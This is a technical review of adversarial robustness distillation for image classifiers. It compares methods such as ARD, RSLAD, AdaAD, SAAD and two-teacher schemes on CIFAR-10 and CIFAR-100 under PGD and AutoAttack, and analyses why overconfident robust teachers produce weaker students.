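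Wide teachers passed on much less robustness. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet had only 5.46% accuracy under attack, although its teacher was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18. The student's clean accuracy was 92.49%, eight points above the teacher's. This is probably because the wide teacher was so confident on the training images that its soft labels differed little from ordinary ones, so the student learned roughly what an ordinary network would.

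On CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes, plain distillation produced a student with only 1.30% robust accuracy and 25.54% clean accuracy. Adding true labels with a weight of 5% raised clean accuracy to 75.94%, but robust accuracy dropped to 0.02%.

### What the new loss adds

With the ResNet-18 teacher, ARD raised the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 50.22%, compared with 46.90% for MobileNetV2 adversarially trained without a teacher. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, the student did better than the adversarially trained network in both clean accuracy (82.63% against 80.50%) and robust accuracy (50.42% against 46.90%). On CIFAR-100, where the student needed a 7% weight on the true labels, its robust accuracy was 27.64%, against 22.80% for adversarial training and 28.36% for the teacher.

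In the first row of the table, the teacher is an ordinary ResNet-18 with no robustness, yet its student reached 44.61% robust accuracy. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on attacked images, and replacing the ordinary teacher with a robust one added 5.6 points. The ordinary teacher did worse than having no teacher, since adversarial training on the plain labels gave 46.90%.

ARD takes as long as adversarial training, about 41 hours on one GPU in these experiments, compared with 5 hours for plain distillation. A faster version, which reuses one gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the student's parameters, also took about 5 hours. Its student reached 37.07%, well below full ARD but above the 21.69% that plain distillation achieved with the same teacher.

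### How a student can beat its teacher

The MobileNetV2 student reached 50.22%, nearly six points above its ResNet-18 teacher's 44.46%. The difference in architecture does not explain this gap, because a ResNet-18 student of the same teacher reached 51.21%. A MobileNetV2 student also outperformed its MobileNetV2 teacher, with 47.95% against 46.90%.

The loss makes such a result possible because it uses the teacher's labels only for clean images. Suppose the teacher gives a clean photograph a 70% probability of being a cat, but a small perturbation makes the teacher classify it as a dog. The student's target for the perturbed photograph is still 70% cat. If the student learns to match that target for every permitted perturbation, it will classify the photograph correctly even when the teacher does not.

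Soft labels can also reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images. In adversarial training, an attacked image keeps the full-confidence label of the original even if the perturbation has made it a less clear example of its class. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as a form of label noise. To address it, the paper adds a robust teacher with the same architecture as the student and chooses the temperature and weighting automatically. This cut the overfitting gap to under 0.5% on every dataset tested.

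However, the teacher has to come from the right stage of training. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) distilled a network into a copy of itself. A teacher saved near its peak robust accuracy reduced the student's overfitting, while one saved at the end of training, after it had overfitted, made the student's overfitting worse.

Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet-18 teacher was also easy for a student to outperform, because it was less robust than the adversarially trained MobileNetV2, which has about a fifth as many parameters. The student of the much stronger TRADES WideResNet stayed six points below its teacher.

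### What the PGD tests left open

Goldblum and colleagues also tested the TRADES WideResNet's student against other attacks. Under 1,000-step PGD, its robust accuracy was 49.98%, compared with 46.51% for the adversarially trained MobileNetV2. Under 20-step PGD from 100 random starting points, the two models scored 50.30% and 46.79% respectively. The student was also more accurate under DeepFool and a version of FGSM with momentum.

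All of these attacks follow the gradient, so testing with them cannot rule out gradient masking. Testing them one at a time can also overstate robustness because, as Croce and Hein point out, two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

AutoAttack came out the following year, and Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, ran it on their own ARD students. A ResNet-18 student's accuracy fell from 52.05% under PGD to 49.19% under AutoAttack. ARD kept its lead over ordinary adversarial training, which fell from 49.11% to 45.83%, but lost its lead over TRADES. With the PGD settings from the TRADES paper, ARD scored 54.20% and TRADES 53.68%, while under AutoAttack they were about level, at 49.19% and 49.23%. For MobileNetV2, ARD stayed ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack, with 48.34% against 47.17%. The ResNet-18 ARD student's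 two PGD scores, 52.05% and 54.20%, differ by more than many published improvements, although both attacks used 20 steps and the same budget.

The transfer tests in the same paper are evidence against gradient masking. PGD examples made on a separate adversarially trained ResNet-50 left the ARD student with 63.49% accuracy, so they were much weaker than direct attacks, whereas masking would have made them stronger. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the student with 56.89%.

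### RSLAD: robust soft labels throughout

ARD still uses the true labels in two places: to guide the attack during training and, when α is below 1, as the target for clean images. Zi and colleagues replaced both with the robust teacher's soft labels and called the result Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD). Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL( student(x), teacher(x) ) + α · KL( student(x + δ), teacher(x) )

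where δ is now the perturbation that makes the second divergence as large as possible. The temperature stays at 1. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What the attack moves the output away from | Target for clean images | Target for attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | True label | None | True label |
| TRADES | The network's own clean output | True label | The network's own clean output |
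| ARD | True label | True label, if α < 1 | Teacher's clean output |
| RSLAD | Teacher's clean output | Teacher's clean output | Teacher's clean output |

Zi and colleagues therefore describe TRADES as self-distillation, with the network as its own teacher.

The CIFAR-10 teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, which reached 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. With RSLAD, the ResNet-18 student reached 51.49%, 2.3 points higher than with ARD, and the MobileNetV2 student reached 50.17%, 1.8 points higher. On CIFAR-100 the gains over ARD were smaller, at 1.05 points for ResNet-18 and 0.59 for MobileNetV2.

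Some of the gain came from training RSLAD for 300 passes through the data, compared with 200 for ARD. With 300 passes, ARD's ResNet-18 student improved from 49.19% to 49.70%. Switching only the attack to soft labels then gave 50.35%, and switching only the targets gave 49.94%. Making both changes gave 51.49%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

The choice of soft labels mattered much more. Zi and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with the RSLAD loss and three kinds of label: robust labels from the adversarially trained teacher, natural labels from an ordinarily trained one, and smoothed labels, which take some probability from the correct class and spread it evenly, whatever the image shows.

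| Soft labels | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothed | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Natural | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Natural labels did worst. An ordinary teacher puts nearly all the probability on the correct class, so its labels contain little information about how the classes resemble each other. Smoothed labels are less confident but contain no such information, and their advantage over natural labels had mostly disappeared by the end of training. Lower confidence alone therefore does not explain the benefit of robust labels, which also prevented almost all of the late decline.

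Zi and colleagues' claim that smoothed and natural labels cannot improve robustness is too strong for smoothed labels. At its best checkpoint, ordinary adversarial training of the same network scored 45.83%, or 44.73% in a run of 300 passes, and smoothed labels did better than both. The comparison is inexact because the RSLAD loss also differs from the adversarial training loss in other ways.

They also repeated the test of showing the teacher the attacked image. Using the teacher's outputs on that image in every loss term lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 51.49% to 49.79%, consistent with what Goldblum and colleagues had found.

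RSLAD students can also beat their teachers under AutoAttack, but by less than the PGD results suggested. A ResNet-18 student scored 50.75%, compared with 49.23% for its ResNet-18 teacher. With a ResNet-50 teacher, the student scored 50.80% to the teacher's 50.47%, and with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, the student scored lower than the teacher. Zi and colleagues call students' ability to beat their teachers "robust underfitting", meaning that a first round of adversarial training leaves a network less robust than its architecture allows.

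### Current scores under AutoAttack

Several newer methods still use a single teacher:

- IAD trusts the teacher's label less where the teacher itself does badly on the attacked image, and relies more on the student's own clean output there.
- AdaAD searches for the perturbation on which teacher and student disagree most.
- PeerAiD trains a second network alongside the student to act as its tutor.
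- IGDM, which developers add to another method, indirectly transfers information about the teacher's gradients.

*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared these methods with a new one, also called CARD. It first distils a student in the usual way, then uses the student's outputs to adjust the teacher, and then trains the student for 30 more passes with the adjusted teacher. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the same group's second method, CGARD. CGARD pairs each attacked image with another altered version on which the teacher is at least as confident in the correct class as on the clean image. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on both.

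The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the usual l-infinity budget of 8. The teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, scores 54.33% on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 48.04% | 45.11% | 24.68% | 23.25% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 49.18% | 46.51% | 22.69% | 23.18% |
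| ARD | 50.01% | 48.67% | 26.42% | 26.02% |
| IAD | 50.10% | 48.06% | 26.80% | 26.36% |
| PeerAiD | 50.25% | 48.76% | 27.97% | 26.92% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.28% | 28.00% | 26.94% |
| AdaAD | 52.02% | 49.95% | 27.80% | 25.55% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 52.65% | 50.34% | 28.17% | 27.44% |
| CGARD | 52.46% | 50.86% | 28.49% | 27.66% |
| CARD on AdaAD with IGDM | 53.10% | 50.37% | 29.00% | 27.74% |

Every distillation method beats both forms of training without a teacher, but the differences among the newest methods are too small to rank them with any confidence. The group's two papers report scores of 49.18% and 47.63% for the same baseline, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and that gap is larger than the spread between AdaAD and CARD. The order can also change between PGD and AutoAttack. Applying CARD to AdaAD lowered the ResNet-18 student's PGD accuracy from 56.17% to 55.68% but raised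 its AutoAttack accuracy from 52.02% to 52.22%.

The best ResNet-18 students are now within about a point of this teacher on CIFAR-10 and nearly level with it on CIFAR-100. However, a stronger teacher often makes the student worse. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled a network with 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy into a ResNet-18 by six methods, including ARD, RSLAD and IGDM. The students scored between 41.73% and 44.75%, while TRADES without a teacher scored 46.46%.

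Small networks can also do better with more training data. Lee and Chung's list of public robust networks includes two of about ResNet-18's size that were trained with additional, artificially generated images. Both networks score higher on CIFAR-10, at 55.54% and 58.50%, than the best distilled ResNet-18 in the table.

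## Why a more robust teacher can give a less robust student

The poor results from the teacher with 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy fit a wider pattern. Lee and Chung took fifteen networks from RobustBench and distilled each one into a ResNet-18 using six methods. The best teacher had an accuracy of 56.94%, the second lowest of the fifteen. Its students averaged 51.87%, compared with 43.17% for students of the most robust teacher and 46.46% for TRADES without a teacher.

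Researchers first blamed the difference in size between teacher and student. Later researchers point to the teacher's confidence on training images that the student cannot learn robustly.

### The capacity gap

Zi and colleagues described the problem in 2021. They used RSLAD to distil six teachers, ranging from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16, into a ResNet-18 student. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to WideResNet-34-10, which is about 4.5 times as large as the student, then fell. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to learn from.

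However, the teachers differed in more than size. The four smaller ones were TRADES networks, while the two largest came from another research group. The student's robustness began to fall at the switch from the TRADES teachers to the other group's.

The fifteen teachers in Lee and Chung's experiment allow a better comparison because several share an architecture. The teacher's architecture does not predict the students' results. Four teachers were WideResNet-28-10 networks, and their students averaged 41.81%, 42.05%, 48.10% and 48.50%. One teacher was a ResNet-18, so there was no capacity gap between teacher and student, yet its students averaged only 45.37%.

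### Confident teachers and robust overfitting

The table shows four of the teachers, which RobustBench lists under an author's surname. The student is a ResNet-18 distilled with RSLAD on CIFAR-10. The fourth column shows how far the student's accuracy under PGD fell from its peak by the end of training.

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Drop from peak | Transferable images |
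| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |

The students of the Bartoldson and Gowal networks showed robust overfitting. Their robust test accuracy began to fall about halfway through training, soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate.

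Lee and Chung examined what a network loses in this decline by comparing adversarially trained ResNet-18s at their peak and at the end of training. Under attack, 10.21% of the test images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, and 3.30% changed the other way. Without an attack, the final networks still classified over 95% of the images in the first group correctly. After overfitting, a smaller perturbation was enough to change how the networks classified these images.

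The two poor teachers were also unusually confident. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes are equally likely. On images attacked through the student, the Bartoldson and Gowal networks' predictions mostly had low entropy, while the entropy of the other two networks' predictions had a wider range.

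Lee and Chung tested whether confident labels make a student unstable. They split the training images in half, trained a student on each half, and measured how far the students' outputs differed under attack. This difference, the adversarial variance, was 0.0059 with the Chen teacher and 0.3058 with the Gowal teacher. They then mixed true labels into the Rebuffi teacher's soft labels, and the variance rose steadily with the share of true labels. This second experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the labels, while the teachers in the first differ in many other ways.

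### Attacks that transfer to the teacher

The last column of the table concerns transferability. Let δ_S be the perturbation that an attacker finds using the student, and δ_T the one found using the teacher. Lee and Chung call a training image transferable if

KL( teacher(x + δ_S), teacher(x) ) ≥ KL( teacher(x + δ_S), teacher(x + δ_T) )

The student's perturbation moves the teacher's output at least as close to what it would be under a direct attack as to what it is on the clean image. The teacher can still classify the image correctly. Among the 20% of training images on which the Gowal teacher was least certain under the student's attacks, it classified 97.06% correctly.

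Among the fifteen teachers, those with a larger share of transferable images generally had more robust students. There were exceptions. One teacher had a share of 81%, but its students averaged 48.84%, while students of the Rebuffi teacher, which had a share of 68%, averaged 50.20%.

In a further experiment with the Bartoldson teacher, they trained a student on all the images for 90 passes and then varied which images they continued with. AutoAttack accuracy was 44.00% with the 4,839 transferable images, 43.05% with the other 45,161, and 44.42% with all of them. The transferable images were more useful per image, but dropping the rest did not help.

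It is harder to say that a lack of transferable images causes the failure. The share of transferable images depends on the student as well as the teacher, so nobody can measure it before training a student, and it also changes with the training method. In their later paper, Lee and Chung themselves treat the lack as a symptom.

### Weighting the training images

The remedy in the first paper is Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD). It multiplies each image's distillation loss by the teacher's entropy on the attacked image:

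w = H( teacher(x + δ_S) )

Images on which the teacher is almost certain then have little influence. Entropy serves as an imperfect substitute for the transferability test, which would require a separate attack on the large teacher for every image. A randomly chosen transferable image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

Lee and Chung added the weighting to AdaAD with IGDM, the strongest of the six methods. With the Gowal teacher, the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 student rose from 44.76% to 50.35%. But SAAD also averages the student's parameters over the later part of training, which the baseline did not do. With the same averaging, the baseline reached 48.18%, so the weighting accounts for about 2.2 of the 5.6 points.

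The main comparisons on other students and datasets showed gains of 0.9 to 6.3 points, but the baselines again lacked averaging, so these gains probably overstate the effect too. The same applies to a test on six attack types not used in training, where accuracy rose from 24.83% to 27.19%.

With a good teacher, the weighting made almost no difference (52.69% against 52.55%). AdaAD with IGDM and the Chen teacher in the table reached 53.45% without weighting, which is higher than SAAD reached with either the Bartoldson or the Gowal teacher. A developer who can choose the teacher should therefore begin by choosing a good one. SAAD is more useful when the teacher is fixed.

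### Images that small networks cannot learn robustly

The first paper did not explain why confident labels cause overfitting. The second, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, traces the problem to a particular set of training images. To find these images, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six training methods: ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers in the table or closely related ones.

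They took every network at its peak robust test accuracy and attacked all 50,000 training images with 10-step PGD. An image belongs to the robustly unlearnable set if all 60 networks misclassify it, and to the learnable set if all 60 classify it correctly. The remaining images belong to neither. They repeated the procedure for four architectures:

| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
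| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The unlearnable set makes up 18% of the training images for MobileNetV2 and 3% for WideResNet-34-10. Most of these images can't simply be corrupt or mislabelled, since larger networks learn them. The set also grows with the perturbation budget. For ResNet-18, it contains 38 images at a budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, 5,217 at the usual budget of 8, and 7,865 at 10.

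Images are classed as "unlearnable" by the network's performance at its peak. If training continues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 eventually fits nearly all of them, but apparently by memorising them. To check this, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels within the unlearnable set and trained a new network. It still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images with the shuffled labels, and its test accuracy peaked and declined just as before. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced test accuracy. Evidently, the network had learned very little from the correct labels of the unlearnable images that it could use on new images.

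### A small model of the failure

Lee and Chung then built a mathematical model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of several patches, like tiles of an image. One patch contains the signal and the others contain random noise. The signal patch is α y **u** in a learnable input and α y **v** in an unlearnable one, where **u** and **v** are perpendicular directions and α is the signal strength. Both directions are robust features, because the attacker's budget is too small to erase a signal of strength α.

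The student is a two-layer network with filters w₁, w₂ and so on. Its output is

f(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩³

where xₚ is patch p and ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩ measures how strongly filter r responds to it. A positive output means class +1. To represent the student's limited capacity, the model forces every filter to be perpendicular to **v**, so the student cannot detect the signal in an unlearnable input.

A network's margin is y · f(X), which is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. The model has two robust teachers, both with large margins on learnable inputs. The "good" teacher doesn't use **v**, so its margin on unlearnable inputs is 0 and it gives each class a probability of 50%. The "bad" teacher uses **v** and has a large margin on those inputs too, so it is the more capable network and is bad only for this student.

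### The gradient at zero margin

Suppose that the student's margin on an attacked input is s and the teacher's margin on the clean input is t. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a margin into the probability of the correct class. The distillation loss is

L = σ(t) · log(1 + e^(−s)) + σ(−t) · log(1 + e^s)

and its slope with respect to the student's margin is

dL/ds = σ(s) − σ(t)

This slope is the student's probability for the correct class minus the teacher's. On an unlearnable input, an untrained student has a margin close to 0, because its weights are small and it cannot detect **v**, so the slope is about 1/2 − σ(t). For the good teacher, t = 0 and the slope is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the input has no effect on training. For a bad teacher with t = 10, the slope is 0.5 − 0.99995, almost exactly −1/2. The true label also gives −1/2, so the confident teacher's soft label has almost the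 same effect as the true label.

A negative slope means that training raises the student's margin. The student can do this only through the noise patches. For each noise patch xₚ, one training step changes filter wᵣ by

(3η/N) · ( σ(t) − σ(s) ) · ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩² · y xₚ

where η is the learning rate and N is the number of training inputs. The filter turns towards the noise that happens to be in this input. Because the response is squared, a filter that responds twice as strongly changes four times as fast, and the growth accelerates until the student has memorised the noise. With the good teacher, if the student's margin drifts above 0, the slope becomes positive and training pushes the margin back down.

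Training on learnable inputs proceeds the same way with either teacher. The student learns **u** early, since the signal is stronger than the noise, and its margins on these inputs grow until they contribute almost no gradient. After that, only unlearnable inputs with confident labels still change the student substantially. This order matches the course of robust overfitting.

An attacker can exploit the memorised noise patch by scaling it to fit the budget and adding it to the noise patches of a new image, with the sign that favours the wrong class. The filter's response to this pattern outweighs the signal from **u**, even though the student has learned that signal correctly.

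Lee and Chung prove that, with high probability, the student's robust error on new learnable inputs is then at least about one half, no better than guessing between two classes. This holds for the bad teacher and for ordinary adversarial training, even when only a few training inputs are unlearnable. With the good teacher, the error approaches zero, and this guarantee still holds after the other students memorise noise. Adversarial training also succeeds if the training set contains no unlearnable inputs.

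### What the simplifications leave open

The proof assumes a weaker attack in training than in testing. The training attacker may change only the signal patch, while the test attacker may change every patch and succeeds by changing the noise patches. Lee and Chung argue that a failure under such idealised training shows that the teacher's labels are at fault. But real adversarial training perturbs every pixel and could penalise some of the memorised patterns, and the theorem does not show why those patterns would survive.

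In the model, the student cannot detect **v** at all and the good teacher is completely uncertain. Real networks are less extreme in both respects. The model also measures error only on learnable test inputs, because the student could do no better than chance on the others.

The capacity argument does not explain every bad teacher either. When Lee and Chung distilled a network into a copy of itself, the overfitted teacher had no more capacity than its student. It was presumably confident because it had memorised the images. The gradient calculation still applies, since it depends only on the teacher's margin, not on the source of its confidence.

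In a simulation of the model, as the share of unlearnable inputs grew, robust test accuracy collapsed under the bad teacher and under adversarial training but stayed high under the good teacher. The simulation used 200 training inputs with 100-dimensional patches. The theorem requires the dimension to exceed at least the square of the number of inputs, here 40,000, so the simulation is evidence that the effect also occurs outside the conditions of the proof.

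### Tests on real images

Lee and Chung built training sets from the learnable images in CIFAR-10 and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the unlearnable share rose, ResNet-18 students overfitted more, both under adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, the student's robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. Its robust accuracy on the training images levelled off below 100%, as one would expect if it was not fitting the unlearnable images.

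Changing the budget gives another test. If the unlearnable images cause the problem, the choice of teacher should hardly matter at small budgets, where few images are unlearnable. The table gives the robust test accuracy of ResNet-18 students, with each teacher's entropy on the unlearnable set in brackets.

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Chen (1.906) | Rebuffi (1.582) | Bartoldson (0.872) | Gowal (0.198) |
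| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

The gap between the best and worst students grows from 2 points at a budget of 2 to 13.6 points at a budget of 8. From a budget of 4 upwards, the students rank in exactly the order of their teachers' entropy. These results fit the prediction, which could easily have failed, but they don't isolate the effect of the unlearnable images, because a larger budget also makes the task harder.

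The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung ran ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM with two further teachers, the larger versions of the Gowal and Chen networks. The Gowal network, with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy and an entropy of 0.059, produced students that scored between 38.40% and 43.91%. The Chen network, with 57.71% and an entropy of 1.882, produced students that scored between 48.66% and 52.73%. The worst method with the Chen network, the less confident teacher, therefore beat the best method with the Gowal network. Accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the Gowal network and 0.53 points with the Chen network.

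### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The rule that Lee and Chung propose is to choose the robust teacher with the highest entropy on the unlearnable images. Training 60 networks to find those images would be expensive, so they use a shortcut:

1. Train one network of the student's architecture with ordinary adversarial training and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies under attack.
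3. Make adversarial examples of those images with 10-step PGD on the same network.
4. Run each candidate teacher on the examples and average its entropy.

They tested this on 19 public CIFAR-10 networks. The correlation between a teacher's entropy and its student's robust accuracy was above 0.9, and it stayed that high when they used TRADES to train the network in the first step. The teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy correlated only weakly with the student's accuracy and, if anything, negatively.

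The rule makes sense only for teachers that are already robust. A network that gave every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy but teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung avoided this problem by considering only teachers more robust than the student could become through adversarial training or TRADES. Their evidence for the correlation comes only from CIFAR-10.

Nobody has yet explained why some robust networks become so confident on these images while others of the same architecture do not. The Chen networks learned by a form of distillation, and training on soft labels may have kept them less confident.

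## One student with several teachers

When no single teacher does everything well, a developer can train the student with several. Robust teachers misclassify more unmodified images than ordinary networks do, so an ordinary network can serve as a second teacher for those images to improve the student's clean accuracy. Combining robust teachers can also improve robustness if they make different mistakes, since the student may avoid some of the mistakes of each. Only the student runs at test time, whereas an ensemble has to run every member.

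*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that several robust teachers can produce a more robust student than one can. There is less evidence for this than for gains in clean accuracy. Adding an ordinary second teacher raises clean accuracy but often lowers robust accuracy, while mixing robust teachers has added a few points in small comparisons. None of the studies below used teachers trained on different attack types, so they cannot show whether a student can combine, for example, one teacher's resistance to l1 attacks with another's resistance to l-infinity attacks.

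### A clean teacher and a robust teacher

Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, give the student one teacher of each kind. Their method, B-MTARD, extends their earlier MTARD. On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher is an ordinary ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack. The robust teacher is a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, which scores 84.91% and 53.08%. The student minimises

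w₁ · KL( student(x), clean teacher(x) ) + w₂ · KL( student(x + δ), robust teacher(x + δ) )

where δ is the perturbation that PGD finds against the student, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1.

The two terms conflict because x and x + δ are nearly the same image. Suppose the clean teacher gives the correct class a probability of 99% on x, and the robust teacher gives it 60% on x + δ. A student that matches both must change its output sharply over a very short distance, but robustness requires the output to change slowly.

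The robust teacher receives the attacked image here. Goldblum and colleagues and Zi's group both found that doing this in single-teacher distillation lowers robust accuracy. The student's adversarial examples can also make a fixed teacher less accurate as training goes on. *CIARD* (2025) addresses this by leaving the robust teacher unchanged for the first 50 of 300 rounds and then training it on those examples too.

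### Balancing the two teachers

An ordinary teacher is far more confident than a robust one, and Zhao's group argue that the student will then learn too much from it. They measure a teacher's "knowledge scale" as

K = log C − H(p)

where C is the number of classes and H(p) is the entropy of the teacher's output. With ten classes, K runs from 0 for a uniform guess to about 2.30 for complete certainty. The clean teacher scored 2.25 and the robust teacher 1.34. The name is misleading, because K measures only confidence. A teacher that is certain of the wrong class scores as high as one that is certain of the right class.

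After each training step, the entropy-based balance raises the temperature of the more confident teacher by 0.001 and lowers the other's by the same amount, within limits of 1 and 10. Both usually start at 1, so the robust teacher's temperature cannot fall and the balance mainly softens the clean teacher's labels. By the end of training, the two scales were 1.25 and 1.32. Softer labels may also help for the reason Lee and Chung identified, which is that very confident labels can make a student memorise images it cannot learn robustly.

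A second algorithm, the normalisation loss balance, adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂. It divides each loss term by its value at the start of training to get the share left to learn. If the clean term has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the attacked term to 60%, the target weights are 0.25 and 0.75. At each step, the actual weights move 2.5% of the way towards these targets.

Together, the two algorithms raised the average of clean accuracy and PGD accuracy by 1.76 points over fixed equal weights. The entropy-based balance alone accounted for 1.43 points.

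### What the weighted accuracy rewards

Zhao and colleagues judge their method by this average, which they call weighted robust accuracy. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 students under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | CIFAR-100, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.00% | 49.03% | 66.02% | 57.75% | 23.26% | 40.51% |
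| ARD | 84.11% | 48.20% | 66.16% | 60.11% | 25.71% | 42.91% |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | 67.49% | 58.25% | 26.50% | 42.38% |
| MTARD | 87.36% | 46.18% | 66.77% | 64.30% | 21.31% | 42.81% |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | 67.82% | 65.08% | 23.98% | 44.53% |

B-MTARD has the best average on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it leads RSLAD by only 0.33 points. Its clean accuracy there is 4.21 points higher than RSLAD's and its robust accuracy 3.54 points lower, making it less robust than TRADES, which uses no teacher. With these figures, B-MTARD makes fewer errors than RSLAD as long as attackers alter less than about 54% of the inputs. That would suit many ordinary applications, but not a system in which one successful attack does serious damage.

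The black-box results look better for B-MTARD, but the attacks were weak. Square Attack, with only 100 queries per image, left B-MTARD with 79.82% accuracy and RSLAD with 72.47%. An ARD student kept 74.60% in the same test, but an ARD student of the same architecture kept 56.89% under Square Attack in Zi's tests. A network with high clean accuracy has a large advantage against such a weak attack.

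### Two teachers and an information bottleneck

In July 2026, a less aggressive use of the clean teacher appeared. The information bottleneck is a principle from information theory. A network should compress its input X into an internal representation Z that keeps what is relevant to the label Y and discards the rest. Formally, it should maximise

I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the strength of the compression. Mutual information is hard to compute in a large network. Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), an existing single-teacher method, therefore uses substitutes. The student matches a robust teacher's soft labels in place of the first term, and matches the teacher's internal features in place of the second.

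In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) add a clean teacher in two ways. In "double distillation", the clean teacher supplies only the soft labels for clean images. In "joint distillation", the student also matches the clean teacher's internal features. Attacked images have a fixed weight of 0.9, and clean images have a weight of 0.1.

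On CIFAR-10, IBD reached 83.62% clean accuracy and 51.78% under AutoAttack. Double distillation reached 84.08% and 51.69%, and joint distillation 84.02% and 51.89%. Adding the clean teacher raised clean accuracy by about half a point with almost no loss of robustness, but training took about 1.5 times as long. Small students benefited less. For a student with one million parameters, joint distillation raised clean accuracy from 78.87% to 79.56% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 44.29% to 43.55%.

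Takahashi and colleagues also compared their methods with B-MTARD, using the harmonic mean of clean accuracy a and robust accuracy b, 2ab / (a + b), which penalises a large gap between the two. On CIFAR-100, B-MTARD scored 65.25% clean and 23.06% robust, while joint distillation scored 59.45% and 28.79%. The choice of mean largely determines the result, because the ordinary averages are nearly equal, at 44.16% and 44.12%, while the harmonic means are 34.10% and 38.79%.

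The table's harmonic mean for RSLAD on CIFAR-10 is wrong. RSLAD's accuracies of 83.40% and 51.49% give 63.67%, not 62.91%, so joint distillation, at 64.16%, leads it by about half a point instead of 1.25 points.

They then added B-MTARD-style balancing to joint distillation. Clean accuracy rose from 84.02% to 86.77%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.89% to 47.14%. Their version differs from B-MTARD in that it compares each teacher's entropy with the student's instead of the other teacher's. Still, the experiment suggests that balancing itself shifts training towards clean images, and that a small fixed weight on the clean teacher is safer for robustness.

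### The single-teacher ceiling in vision-language models

*MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-teacher design to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. The clean teacher is an original CLIP model, the robust teacher is an adversarially trained one, and the student is a smaller CLIP model.

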